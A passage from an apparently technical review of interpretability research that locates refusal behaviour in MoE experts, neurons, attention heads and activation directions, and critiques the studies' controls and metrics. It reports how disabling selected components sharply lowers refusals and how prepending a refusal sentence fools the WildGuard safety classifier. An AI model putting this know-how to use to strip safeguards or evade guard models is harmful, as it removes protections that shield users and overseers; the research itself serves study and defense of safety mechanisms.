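This experiment provides limited evidence about safety. Its statistics measure expert use on Wikipedia text, whereas a safety score compares expert use on harmful and harmless prompts. An expert's average activity could predict its importance poorly even if the change in its activity between the two kinds of prompt predicted it well. The experiment also compared only experts that the router had already selected for the same token, so it did not test whether routing frequency can distinguish them from experts the router did not select. All three models use many small experts and activate at most one in eight of them. Mixtral, which activates two of its eight experts, may have less redundancy.

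Removing one expert at a time is also a weak test when others can compensate. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) identified the experts that the router in Qwen3-30B-A3B most often selects for words on a topic, such as religion. They then removed one of these experts on prompts where the router had selected it. Across 64 prompts about religion, this lowered the probability of religious words by 0.26 percentage points more than removing a control expert did. The confidence interval for this difference ran from a 0.62-point reduction to a 0.04-point increase, so there may have been no difference.

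When the researchers made the model use one expert of the same kind in each of 16 middle layers, English religious words became about seven times as likely as with randomly chosen experts. The researchers had selected the experts using Chinese religious words, so the model could not simply be repeating the words used for selection. Random experts with the same activation frequency or the same output norm did not reproduce the effect.

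These results resemble the OR arrangement, in which a component can produce an effect but isn't necessary for it. Part of the difference may also come from the strength of the intervention, which gave each chosen expert about 96% of the routing weight, compared with about 42% for a top-ranked expert in normal use. At a setting close to the normal weight, religious words were still 3.5 times as likely as in the unmodified model. The effect disappeared when the researchers set an expert's weight to an equal share among the eight active experts.

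Athmaram and colleagues also found that changing the probabilities of topic words barely altered what the model wrote. For the topic of money, the probability of related words rose to 3.6 times its level with random experts, but these words still made up only about 1% of the text. A study of refusal that measured only first-token probabilities could similarly overstate an expert's importance.

### Suppressing experts in Mixtral

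Siddiky's Mixtral study starts with routing scores and then examines actual refusals. Siddiky computed each expert's routing frequency and a gradient score, which measures how sensitive the model's prediction error on a prompt is to that expert's router weights. By gradient score, 245 of the 256 experts showed no clear preference for harmful or harmless prompts, compared with 216 by frequency. Eight of the ten experts with the highest gradient scores were the same for both kinds of prompt, compared with three of the top ten by frequency.

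For each score, Siddiky suppressed the five experts most strongly associated with harmless prompts and compared responses to 100 harmful prompts with and without the suppression.

| Responses to 100 harmful prompts | Experts chosen by frequency | Experts chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals before | 24 | 34 |
| Refusals after | 14 | 22 |
| Refusals that became answers | 18 | 15 |
| Answers that became refusals | 8 | 3 |

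If suppression had no effect, changes in the two directions would be equally likely. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would then occur by chance about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 15 to 3 less than 1% of the time. The evidence that suppression reduced refusals is therefore stronger for the gradient-chosen set.

Neither result shows that the choice of experts caused the reduction, because the study had no control that suppressed five randomly chosen experts. Suppressing any five might disturb Mixtral enough to change some of its responses. The sizes of the two reductions also can't be compared, because the unmodified model refused 24 prompts in one run and 34 in the other. This difference of 10 is about as large as the reductions of 10 and 12 that the study attributes to suppression.

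It is also surprising that these experts would support refusal, because the router used the frequency-chosen ones more on harmless prompts. A ranking by harmful-minus-harmless activity would put them at the bottom. If suppressing them does weaken refusal, an expert can rank low on that score and still matter for refusal. But Siddiky did not suppress experts used more on harmful prompts, or experts used about equally on both, and the rankings are based on only 20 prompts, so the result may have nothing to do with the experts being used more on harmless prompts.

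A later comparison, *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* (Siddiky, Zhu and Dong, 2026), does include random controls. It found that, across five models, gradient sensitivity was generally better than routing frequency at identifying which experts affect refusals.

Gradient scores can still go wrong in a way specific to mixture-of-experts models, because replacing an expert can cause later layers to select different experts, which makes the output change abruptly. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing experts in 32 combinations for each of 24 multiple-choice questions and measuring how much the model's preference between two answers changed. A simple gradient estimate identified 54% of the five most influential combinations in Qwen3.6 and 63% in Gemma 4.

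When Xu and colleagues made later layers keep their original experts, the error of a more refined gradient method fell by a factor of more than 200 in Qwen3.6 and almost 90 in Gemma 4. The interventions kept over 90% of their average effect, so nearly all of the error came from changes in later expert selection. A correction for these changes raised the share of influential combinations found to 79% and 83%, but it currently takes more computation than running the interventions directly. Xu and colleagues did not study refusal, and their gradient differs from Siddiky's, but both are local estimates that can miss abrupt changes in expert selection.

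### Disabling the experts that *SAFEx* selects

*SAFEx* provides the best evidence that a score based only on routing can find experts that matter for refusal. It picks "safety control" experts by stability selection, and disabling these experts lowered the refusal rate by about 20 percentage points in all four models.

| Model | Experts disabled | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
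| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

These effects are large, given that the experts make up less than 1% of the total in each model. The selection may work better than the tests on ordinary text would suggest because it compares plain harmful requests with jailbreaks, which models refuse less often. This comparison partly reflects the model's response, unlike one between harmful and harmless prompts, but it also reflects the difference in wording between plain requests and jailbreaks.

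The masking experiment has no control with random experts either. *SAFEx* compares its selections with random experts only when it trains probes to recognize harmful prompts. The version without stability selection serves as a partial control, since disabling its 15 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B caused a drop of only 7 points. This makes it less likely that disabling any dozen or so frequently used experts would have caused a 22-point drop. But this is one comparison in one model, and the two sets of experts may have differed in how often the router used them.

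The experiment measured only refusal rates, so some of the drop could come from confused replies instead of greater willingness to help. In every model, about three quarters of the refusals remained after the experts were disabled, so most refusals did not depend on those experts. *SAFEx* describes its experts as individually critical, but the smallest set in these results has two experts.

Results for sets can differ from results for single experts even when every expert in the set contributes. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score is positive, the score is 2, and twelve experts contribute 0.2 each. Removing one of them lowers the score to 1.8, and the model still refuses. Removing all twelve lowers it to −0.4, and the model complies. The weak results for single experts are therefore compatible with the large effects in *SAFEx*. An expert's Shapley value would account for such combinations.

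### Domain experts and driver experts

Research on ordinary tasks has given names to the two properties that routing scores tend to confuse. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, call an expert a domain expert if the router prefers it for one kind of text, and a driver expert if disturbing it substantially changes the model's output. Their domain score for expert $i$ uses only routing records, while their driver score requires an intervention:

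$$\text{domain}_i = (1 - H_i)\,A_i, \qquad \text{driver}_i = D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q_i)$$

Here $A_i$ is how often the router activates the expert on that kind of text, and $H_i$ measures the router's uncertainty about it. $P$ is the model's probability distribution over outputs in an ordinary run, and $Q_i$ is the distribution after the router's scores are disturbed. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are.

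The researchers identified both types in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE, and some experts belonged to both. They then lowered the routing weights of one type at a time and measured accuracy.

| Task and model | Original | Domain experts weakened | Driver experts weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Mixtral | 80.1% | 78.1% | 75.2% |
| Math, DeepSeek-MoE | 84.6% | 81.3% | 75.8% |
| Math, Qwen-MoE | 81.2% | 80.4% | 75.0% |
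| General knowledge, Mixtral | 63.2% | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| General knowledge, DeepSeek-MoE | 47.6% | 45.5% | 47.0% |
| General knowledge, Qwen-MoE | 60.1% | 59.0% | 59.1% |

On math, weakening the driver experts lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points, while weakening the domain experts lowered it by at most about 3. On general knowledge the differences were small, and in two of the models the domain experts mattered slightly more. On recognizing emotions in dialogue, weakening either type lowered accuracy by at least 5 points in every model, with larger losses for driver experts. Domain experts therefore have some effect, but how strongly an expert is associated with math text is a poor guide to how much math performance depends on it.

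These numbers call for some caution, partly because Hu and colleagues did not weaken random experts for comparison. The test may also favor driver experts, since both it and the driver score involve changes to routing. When the researchers strengthened the experts instead, they reported math accuracies for the two types that were identical to four digits in all three models. This looks like an error in the table, since weakening the two types gave different results.

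A harmful-minus-harmless routing score identifies something like domain experts for harmful text, but a team that wants to know which experts refusals depend on needs to find driver experts.

### Tracing a fact to one expert or to a pair

An intervention may show that a layer's experts matter even though no single expert produces the effect. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) examined how models complete statements such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". They added noise to the model's representation of the road's name, which weakened the model's preference for "Virginia" over a wrong answer such as "Milan". Then they restored parts of the original activity to see how much of the preference returned.

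They first restored the combined output of all the active experts in a layer, and used 128 facts to pick the layer where this had the largest effect. From the experts in that layer that were active on at least half of the facts, they picked the one that restored the most on average. They then tested both choices on another 128 facts, which prevents an expert from ranking high merely because of luck in the first set.

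In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, restoring the layer raised the preference by 0.90 on the logit difference, and restoring the single expert raised it by 0.46. Other experts active in the same layer had much smaller effects on average. The expert's contribution also depended on the fact, since inserting its activity from a different fact slightly lowered the preference. But the expert had the largest effect among active experts on only 53 of the 115 facts where a ranking was possible, and restoring it never made the correct word the model's top choice.

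In Mixtral, the same procedure picked an expert that was active on 91 of the first 128 facts. That expert restored only 0.10 of the layer's 0.46 and did worse than the other active expert in the layer. But the pair of experts the router had selected restored 0.30 more than random pairs. The useful contribution seems to come from the pair, so ranking experts individually would misrepresent it. Lu and colleagues point out that routing frequency alone could not have revealed this difference between the models.

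The study used noise to corrupt the prompt, a method that Zhang and Nanda advise against because it can create abnormal activity. It also kept the router's selections fixed, so it doesn't show what would happen if the router could choose a replacement. A study of refusal could use the same design with matched harmful and harmless prompts instead of noise.

### What routing scores can support

These experiments support using routing scores to choose which experts to test, but not to decide which ones cause refusals. The scores can sometimes identify experts that affect refusals, as *SAFEx* shows, but how well they do so varies by model. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* found that experts with large routing differences between harmful and harmless prompts influenced refusals more than randomly chosen experts in only one of three models.

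One likely reason is that routing depends more on what a request is about than on how the model responds. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared routing on a refusal and on a compliant reply to the same harmful request, in three models. Routing was more similar between these two replies than between refusals of two different requests. Routing also diverged less between harmful and harmless prompts with the same topic and structure (0.10, where 0 means identical routing) than between randomly paired ones (about 0.23). The replies in the first comparison were supplied text, so that test shows how models process refusals, not how they come to refuse.

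If a model uses mostly the same experts when it refuses as when it complies, the difference must lie largely in what those experts compute or in other parts of the model, such as attention heads. A routing score measures neither, so a low score is then weak evidence that an expert is unimportant for refusal. A high score may reflect only the topic.

A score based on removing experts avoids this problem but takes more computation. *Awakening Dormant Experts* (2026), which aims to reduce false statements, scores each expert by how much the model's loss rises without it, averaged over many tokens. This is meant to find experts that the model needs but the router rarely favors. A version for refusal would have to measure complete responses, and it could still miss experts whose removal other components compensate for.

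Researchers who keep using routing scores could make their results much more convincing by also suppressing random sets of experts that match the selected set in size, layers and frequency of use. If the selected set were no different from 19 such random sets, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of lowering refusals more than all of them. This comparison takes 20 interventions instead of one, still far fewer than testing every expert. Suppressing the same sets on harmless requests would show whether the model has lost its refusals or stopped working properly.

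## Tests on neurons, attention heads and directions

Most of the expert studies lack comparisons with randomly chosen components, but these are more common in research on neurons and attention heads. Researchers can intervene on each of a model's thousand or so heads, but they usually need a correlational screen to choose which neurons to test.

### From a million neurons to about ninety

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) shows the uses and limits of such a screen. The study examined ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, to find out whether the neurons that make them refuse harmful text also make them refuse harmful images. It uses "neuron" broadly, for single numbers in the output of attention as well as units inside the MLPs.

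For text, they first trained probes on the model's activity at the end of the prompt, using 900 harmful and 900 harmless requests. Each neuron's score was the absolute value of its Cohen's $d$, with the sign of its probe weight. Neurons whose scores were more than three standard deviations from their layer's average passed the screen, leaving 1,800 to 2,300 candidates per model.

Li and colleagues labeled prompts by the model's response to avoid selecting neurons that merely detect weapons or other topics. But they kept only the harmful prompts that the model refused and the harmless prompts that it answered. The labels therefore matched the prompts' harmfulness in every case, so only the causal test could distinguish a component that detects harm from one that produces refusals.

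In the causal test, they replaced one candidate's activity on a harmful request with its average over harmless requests. They measured how much the first-token refusal probability fell, averaged over 250 harmful requests. Any disturbance can move this probability a little, so they did the same with 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool, spread across layers in the same proportions as the candidates. If $\Delta_n$ is the average drop for neuron $n$, its test statistic is

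$$Z_n = \frac{\Delta_n - \mu_{\text{control}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the drops for the controls. A high $Z_n$ means that the neuron's effect is unusually large for that model. It does not mean that the effect is large in absolute terms.

Testing many neurons produces false positives. With 500 irrelevant neurons and a p-value cut-off of 0.05, about 25 would pass by chance. Li and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the longest list whose last member, in position $k$, satisfies

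$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05 \times \frac{k}{500}$$

If 50 neurons pass, the largest p-value among them is at most 0.005. This keeps the expected share of false positives on the list to about 5% if the p-values are accurate, which here depends on the effects of irrelevant neurons following a normal distribution. If a few irrelevant neurons have very large effects, the true share could be higher.

After three rounds, the procedure had confirmed between 48 and 130 causal neurons per model, 88 on average. The causal test was limited to 500 candidates, taken from the top of the ranking. The first round alone confirmed 34 to 76 neurons, or 7% to 15% of that limit. It left at least 1,300 other candidates untested, so their share of causal neurons is unknown. Dividing 88 by the 2,000 screened neurons, which gives about 4%, therefore doesn't measure how many of the screened neurons are causal.

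The study also doesn't show how many of the neurons that failed the screen affect refusals, only that some with high scores do. If 1% of those that failed affected refusals, there would be about 10,000 of them in a model with a million neurons, far more than the confirmed set. But a sample of 300 controls would contain only about three, and the analysis would treat them as part of the background.

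### What the later rounds found

Li and colleagues repeated the procedure because of self-repair. In the second and third rounds, they held all previously confirmed neurons at their average activations on harmless prompts, trained new probes and tested new candidates. The first round found only 38% to 78% of the neurons eventually confirmed. In Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking, the second round confirmed more neurons than the first.

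| Model | Neurons confirmed, rounds 1 + 2 + 3 | Refusals on similar prompts (judge) | Refusals on new prompts (judge) | Refusals on new prompts (phrases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76 + 22 + 7 | −21.0 | −16.5 | −28.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 34 + 10 + 4 | −33.0 | −21.0 | −22.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55 + 26 + 11 | −15.5 | −7.5 | −18.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50 + 10 + 13 | −14.5 | −4.5 | −28.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 + 30 + 3 | −9.0 | −7.5 | −30.5 |
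| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 50 + 55 + 25 | −9.0 | −7.5 | −35.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60 + 11 + 11 | −21.0 | −15.0 | −21.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 43 + 21 + 13 | −18.5 | −11.5 | −22.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64 + 29 + 30 | −17.5 | −2.0 | −23.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 40 + 1 + 10 | −29.5 | −8.0 | −17.0 |

The last three columns give the change in the refusal rate, in percentage points, when all the confirmed neurons are ablated together.

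The neurons found in later rounds are not necessarily backups. Each round removes the confirmed neurons from the candidate pool, which frees places in the budget of 500 for candidates that ranked too low to be included in the first round. New probes also produce a new ranking. A second round would probably have found some additional neurons even if the first set had been left working. Running the second round with the first set still working would show how many of the later discoveries depend on self-repair.

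Ablating the whole set lowered refusals in every model, both on held-out prompts from the original sources and on 200 prompts from a different test set, Do-Not-Answer. In the seven models with complete results, scores on a broad knowledge test changed by at most 0.3 points, which makes it unlikely that the models had simply broken down. Li and colleagues compared individual neurons with controls, but they report no ablation of random sets of the same size, so there is no baseline for the joint effect.

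### Losing the decision or losing the wording

The last two columns of the table measure refusals in the same responses, one by counting stock refusal phrases and the other by using a judge that reads the whole response. In Gemma-4-31B, the share of responses with stock refusal phrases fell by 23.5 points, but the judge's refusal rate fell by only 2 points, or four responses out of 200. The ablation seems to have changed the wording of this model's refusals far more than how often it refuses. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the two measures fell by 22.5 and 21.0 points, so most of the responses that lost a refusal phrase also stopped refusing.

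Li and colleagues divide the judge's figure by the phrase-matching figure. A ratio near zero suggests that the neurons control wording, and a ratio near one suggests that they affect the decision. On a second set of 472 harmful requests, the ratio ranged from 0.09 in Qwen3.5-9B to 1.88 in GLM-4.1V. A ratio above one can occur when a model still opens with an apology but then answers anyway. The ratio also depends on the prompts. Gemma's was 0.09 on Do-Not-Answer, which suggests that its neurons control wording, but 0.97 on the second set, which suggests that they affect the decision.

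Some confusion of this kind is likely because the causal test selected neurons by their effect on the probability of the first tokens of 17 stock refusal phrases. Li and colleagues count eight of the ten models as showing an effect on the decision, but one of those eight has a ratio of only 0.37, meaning that nearly two thirds of the change in phrases was not matched by a change in the judge's count.

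### Why the image neurons failed on new images

For images, the researchers paired 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless pictures with the same neutral text, which asked for the steps of the activity shown. The search covered one more type of component than the search for text neurons, yet it confirmed only 40 neurons across all ten models, with between zero and nine in each. GLM-4.1V had none, but it refused fewer than 6% of the harmful images to begin with, so there was little behavior to locate. Gemma-4-31B also had none, although it refused more than 90% as measured by phrase matching.

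The confirmed neurons had large effects on held-out images from the same collection. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ablating one neuron lowered refusals on these images by 40 points but had no effect on images from other sources. Across the eight models with confirmed image neurons, the change in refusals on new data ranged from a drop of 6.3 points to a rise of 3.7. In the condition closest to the original, which paired a harmful image with the same neutral text, ablating the image neurons increased refusals in six of the eight models, in one case by 24 points.

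Li and colleagues attribute the failure to surface features of the detection images, and the composition of the data supports this explanation. One dataset supplied 82.5% of the harmful images, while the harmless ones came from three others. Any difference in style between the datasets would separate harmful from harmless images as reliably as the harm itself, so a neuron that responds to style could pass the screen. If the model also uses style as a cue for refusing, the neuron could pass the causal test too, and it would be a real mediator of refusal on those images.

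The text neurons carried over to images much better. With harmful images and neutral text, ablating them lowered refusals by 9 to 33 points in nine of the ten models. Refusals didn't change in GLM-4.1V, which rarely refused such images. These neurons probably belong to a later stage that turns a judgment of harm into a refusal, whether the harm is in the text or the image. If they only recognized harmful wording, ablating them should have had little effect when the text was neutral.

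### Directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts

Li and colleagues also looked for directions in activation space. At one layer per model, they found the directions that best separate harmful from harmless inputs, removed the top $k$ of them, and counted stock refusal phrases. They compared the result with removing $k$ random directions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Directions removed | Text, best-separating | Text, random | Images, best-separating | Images, random |
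|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

They conclude from these figures that safety on text occupies about five directions and safety on images at least fifty. I don't put much weight on either number. The text effect levels off after five directions, but at a drop of five points, so most refusals do not depend on the removed directions.

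For images, going from 5 to 50 directions adds 20 points to the measured effect, but random directions account for 14 of those, so only 6 remain after subtracting the random baseline.

The weak text result resembles component $A$ in the invented model. In four of the five models tested, ablating the five directions that best separate harmful from harmless text changed refusals by only 2 to 7 points. In GLM-4.1V, refusals dropped by 48 points. The other four models may use different directions for refusing, or their later layers may rebuild what the ablation removed at one layer.

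### An activation contrast that worked

A contrast in activity can also identify neurons with large effects. In a 2024 study, Chen and colleagues ranked neurons by how much their activity changed with safety training, then tested the 20,000 highest-ranked ones by patching. At every token, they ran the safety-trained model on the text so far and copied the activity of those neurons into the version without safety training, which then chose the next token. This tests the neurons over a whole response instead of at a single position.

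A separate scoring model rated how harmful the responses were, with lower scores for safer ones. On the BeaverTails test set, the results were as follows:

| Model | Without safety training | Patched | With safety training | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral-7B | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma-7B | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |

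Chen and colleagues report that patching recovered over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance. For Gemma, the patched score is 93% of the safety-trained score, but the unpatched score was already 60% of it, so the share of the gap between the unpatched and safety-trained scores that patching closed is more informative. On HarmBench, a different set of harmful requests, patching closed 71% to 82% of this gap. Patching random neurons from the same layers had no effect, and patching blocks of 20,000 neurons quickly became less effective further down the ranking.

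The study's design helps explain this success. It used the same text for both versions of the model, and its safety training only rescaled the activity of MLP neurons. Every change from training therefore passed through the neurons that the score ranked. Copying the activity of all of them should have reproduced the safety-trained model, so the experiment could only show how concentrated the change was. When developers retrain all the weights, part of the change may be in the attention heads, and a ranking of neurons would miss it.

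The mediation formula suggests another reason. In the linear model, patching a set of neurons $S$ changes the output by

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i b_i$$

where $a_i$ is now the difference in neuron $i$'s activity between the two versions of the model. Neurons that barely changed have an $a_i$ near zero and contribute almost nothing, whatever their $b_i$. A few neurons changed far more than the rest: in Llama-2-7B, only 876 had a change score above 0.1. A set with the largest changes can therefore carry most of the total effect even if the ranking within the set is poor. Training also tends to push activity in directions that improve the response, so $a_i$ and $b_i$ are less likely to be unrelated than in a comparison of two kinds of prompt.

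This also limits what the random control can show. Its neurons came from the same layers as the selected neurons but were not matched for how much they changed, so the control mostly confirms that copying a small change has a small effect.

Chen and colleagues found that the same neurons supported either safety or helpfulness, depending on their activity. They took about 15,000 neurons that appeared in both their safety and helpfulness rankings, and used patching to copy the neurons' activity from a version of Llama-2 trained for helpfulness into the version trained for safety. Helpfulness improved, but the harmfulness score rose by 9.7, about as much as safety training had lowered it.

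### Scoring heads by ablation

Comparing a model before and after safety training can miss a component that matters for safety but that the training never altered. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, found that disabling one attention head in Llama-2-7b-chat greatly weakened the model's refusals. Yet when they replaced all of the model's attention weights with those of the base model, from before safety training, it stayed almost as safe. Safety training therefore does not seem to have put the relevant ability in that head.

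They found the head with a score called Ships, which relies on intervention from the start. For a harmful prompt $q$ and a head $h$, it is the divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the head:

$$\text{Ships}(q, h) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(q) \parallel p_{\text{without } h}(q)\big)$$

Llama-2-7b-chat has 1,024 heads, so it is feasible to ablate each one without first screening for candidates. A version of the test for whole sets of prompts measures how far ablating a head rotates the main directions of the model's final activity. It took about six hours on one graphics processor, whereas Zhou and colleagues estimate that generating full responses for every head would have taken about 850 hours.

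The divergence has no sign, so it is large whether the model moves from refusing to answering or from one refusal phrase to another. Zhou and colleagues argue that refusals are so uniform that any large departure probably leads toward an answer, and they checked this by generating responses. When they chose the top head separately for each prompt, the share of harmful requests answered rose from 4% to 64% in Llama-2-7b-chat and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna-7B. Choosing one head for a whole dataset was nearly as effective in Llama-2 (58 and 63 points on two datasets) but much less effective in Vicuna (24 and 13 points).

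These figures depend on a list of keywords. A response counted as safe if it contained a word such as "illegal" or "However", repeated itself, or was very short. Any other response counted as an answer, even a fluent one that avoided the question. The jump in Llama-2 is large enough to be hard to dismiss, but the exact percentages are less certain than those from a judge.

The choice of ablation method mattered even more. One method made a head attend equally to all earlier tokens, and the other shrank its output to almost nothing. Their top-ten lists had hardly any heads in common. Disabling one to five heads chosen for a whole dataset raised the share of requests that Llama-2 answered by 58 to 72 percentage points with the first method, and by at most 3 with the second.

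Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the important heads extract safety information from the prompt, and that redundancy hides their importance when their output is removed. But a head with uniform attention still writes to the residual stream, and its output now averages over tokens it would normally give little weight. Later layers may respond to this misleading signal, a problem known as spoofing. In that case, bad input from the head could disrupt refusals even if they don't depend on its normal contribution. Because the two methods ranked different heads first, comparing them doesn't show which explanation is right. A more direct test would be to shrink the output of the head that ranked first under uniform attention.

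### Heads that work against refusal

Some attention heads lower the chance of a refusal. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) looked for such heads in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They trained a probe to predict refusals and applied it at each token. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning, then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better aligned models showed little or no such fall.

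The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, so it could have been detecting harmful content. The sharp fall is some evidence against this. The request is the same before and after the fall, so something else that the probe responds to must have changed.

To trace the fall to individual heads, Yin and colleagues took the vector $o_h$ that each head adds to the residual stream at that point and passed it through the probe:

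$$s_h = w \cdot o_h + b$$

The constant $b$ is the same for every head, so the ranking depends on $w \cdot o_h$, the head's direct contribution to the probe's reading. A few heads, mostly in later layers, had strongly negative contributions. This score does not count the effect of a head that acts only through other heads, like $D$ in the invented model.

The researchers then ablated the most negative heads. Removing 10% of the heads more than doubled the probe's refusal score, but this is weak evidence, since removing negative terms from a sum raises it unless later components respond. The change in actual responses is more convincing, as harmful outputs fell below 10% with 3% of the heads removed. Before any change, the rate on JailbreakBench was about 32% in the study's two smaller distilled models.

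Yin and colleagues calculate the refusal rate as one minus the rate of harmful outputs, so a garbled response counts as a refusal. They limited this part of the experiment to 3% of the heads because removing more could make the text incoherent, and they adjusted the remaining activity to keep its size stable. They also cite self-repair as a reason for caution. The result supports the view that these heads suppress refusals, but a count of clear refusals would be stronger evidence.

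### Neurons and heads under the same test

Most comparisons between neuron and head studies are unreliable because the models, prompts and measures all differ. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, September 2026) applied much the same test to both neurons and heads. The study gave eight models the same harmful requests in two formats. In one, the model replied in prose. In the other, it could carry out the request with tools, such as a program that sends email. All eight models refused less often with tools, by 16 to 84 percentage points.

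The researchers looked for components that contribute to a harm direction, the difference between average activity on harmful and harmless requests. For each neuron in four late layers, they calculated its contribution by multiplying its activity by how strongly its output points along that direction, then compared this contribution on harmful and harmless requests. This captures part of what an activation contrast misses, because a very active neuron scores low if it writes in another direction. They then selected the neurons whose contribution was larger in one format than in the other, set their activity to its average on harmless requests, and measured how far the final harm reading fell on new requests.

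In the seven models without experts, the selected neurons lowered this reading more than random neurons that came from the same layers and had similar total contributions. This held in all 56 comparisons, which covered both formats and four set sizes. The selected attention heads did less well. Random heads had a reliably larger effect than the selected ones in 6 of 28 comparisons. Heads selected for the other format had the larger effect in 8 of the 28, which never happened with neurons.

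One reason for the difference may be that late neurons have few layers left in which anything can counteract them, so their direct contribution predicts their total effect well. Heads in the same layers also feed the MLPs that follow, and other heads may compensate when they are removed. But the comparison was not exact, because the neuron sets contained between 200 and 8,000 neurons, the head sets contained only 4 or 16 heads, and the researchers measured the heads' effect three layers earlier. The neuron result also did not hold in gpt-oss-20b, the only mixture-of-experts model, where the neurons selected for conversation had less effect than random ones at every set size.

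In the dense models, 81% to 100% of requests had a lower reading along the harm direction with tools than without. This drop may not mean that the model represents the requests as less harmful, because switching formats changes activity in many ways at once. Rodríguez and colleagues measured the shift along 400 random directions, relative to the normal spread along each. The shift along the harm direction fell between the 26th and 60th percentiles in every model, so it was not unusually large.

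None of these neuron and head tests measured refusals. Rodríguez and colleagues used the harm reading instead because most of the models refused nearly every request in conversation, leaving too few answered requests to estimate a refusal direction. Where they could estimate both directions, the two were closely aligned. But their results show that the harm reading can't replace a measure of refusals. Among the third of requests with the lowest harm readings, refusal rates at comparable readings differed between the formats by 43 to 98 percentage points. Neurons that reliably support the harm reading may therefore have a large effect on refusals in one format and hardly any in the other.

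## Choosing evidence for monitoring, protecting and repairing safe behavior

The evidence a team needs depends on what it plans to do with the model components. Neurons that help detect harm without controlling refusals could still work well in a monitor. They would be poor neurons to protect if the team wants the model to keep refusing while being trained for another purpose.

### Monitoring needs stable prediction

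A monitor only has to predict, so a correlational score is the right kind of evidence for it, as long as the correlation holds on the requests the monitor will receive in use. Component $A$ in the invented model, for example, would be excellent at detecting harmful requests, although it has no effect on the refusal score.

Further training can break the correlation between a model's refusal signal and its behavior. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tracked how strongly each layer favored refusing and complying tokens after fine-tuning on harmless data. The refusal signal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and went higher, so the model complied. An alarm that compared the two signals would have gone off, unlike one that checked only for a missing refusal signal.

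A correlation can also fail when somebody exploits it. Safety guards are separate models that check prompts and responses for harmful content. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined the training data of WildGuard, the classifier that agreed well with human labels of refusals on XSTest. All 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in the data are labeled "unharmful". A guard could learn from this that refusal phrases mean a response is safe. To test this, the researchers inserted a sentence such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" at the start of harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. At least one of three such sentences changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to unharmful for 37.7% of the harmful responses. Three control sentences, including "The capital of France is Paris", did so for only 0.7%.

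Removing the shortcut could damage the guard's ability to recognize real refusals if both depend on the same components. Feng and colleagues tested this with the switches from *SafeSeek*. In each of seven guards, they searched for a small set of heads and neurons to turn off. The components left on had to reproduce the guard's normal verdicts, and with the switches reversed, the model had to reproduce its mistaken ones. With the selected components off, a refusal sentence could flip the verdict on an average of 3.4% of harmful responses, down from 16.4%. Turning them off also helped when the sentence came in the middle or at the end, although the search had used only sentences at the start. In the five guards that label refusals, the F1 score for recognizing them, which reflects both misses and false alarms, changed by at most 2.1 points.

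Feng and colleagues conclude that the shortcut and legitimate refusal recognition are partially separable. The masking shows that some components can be removed without much harm to refusal recognition. But the search rewarded sets that preserved the guard's verdicts on ordinary refusals and answers, so its success doesn't show that the shortcut and refusal recognition mostly use different components.

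Some of the improvement in the smaller LlamaGuard3 model may also have come from it becoming more likely to label any response harmful. The share of responses that could be flipped fell from 18.1% to 0.4%. On the unmodified test set, the model caught 77.3% of harmful responses, up from 64.2%, but its F1 score for harmfulness fell slightly. These figures imply that the share of its "harmful" verdicts that were correct dropped from about 70% to 56%.

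Reading a model's activations is even less reliable for finding out why it did something. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, a study from Anthropic, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline called CHIVE that looks for unexpected behavior in a model's responses, then edits the prompt and measures how often the behavior occurs in new responses. In one case, a model made a coding error because a function's parameters had misleading names. This explanation predicts that the error should disappear if the parameters are renamed.

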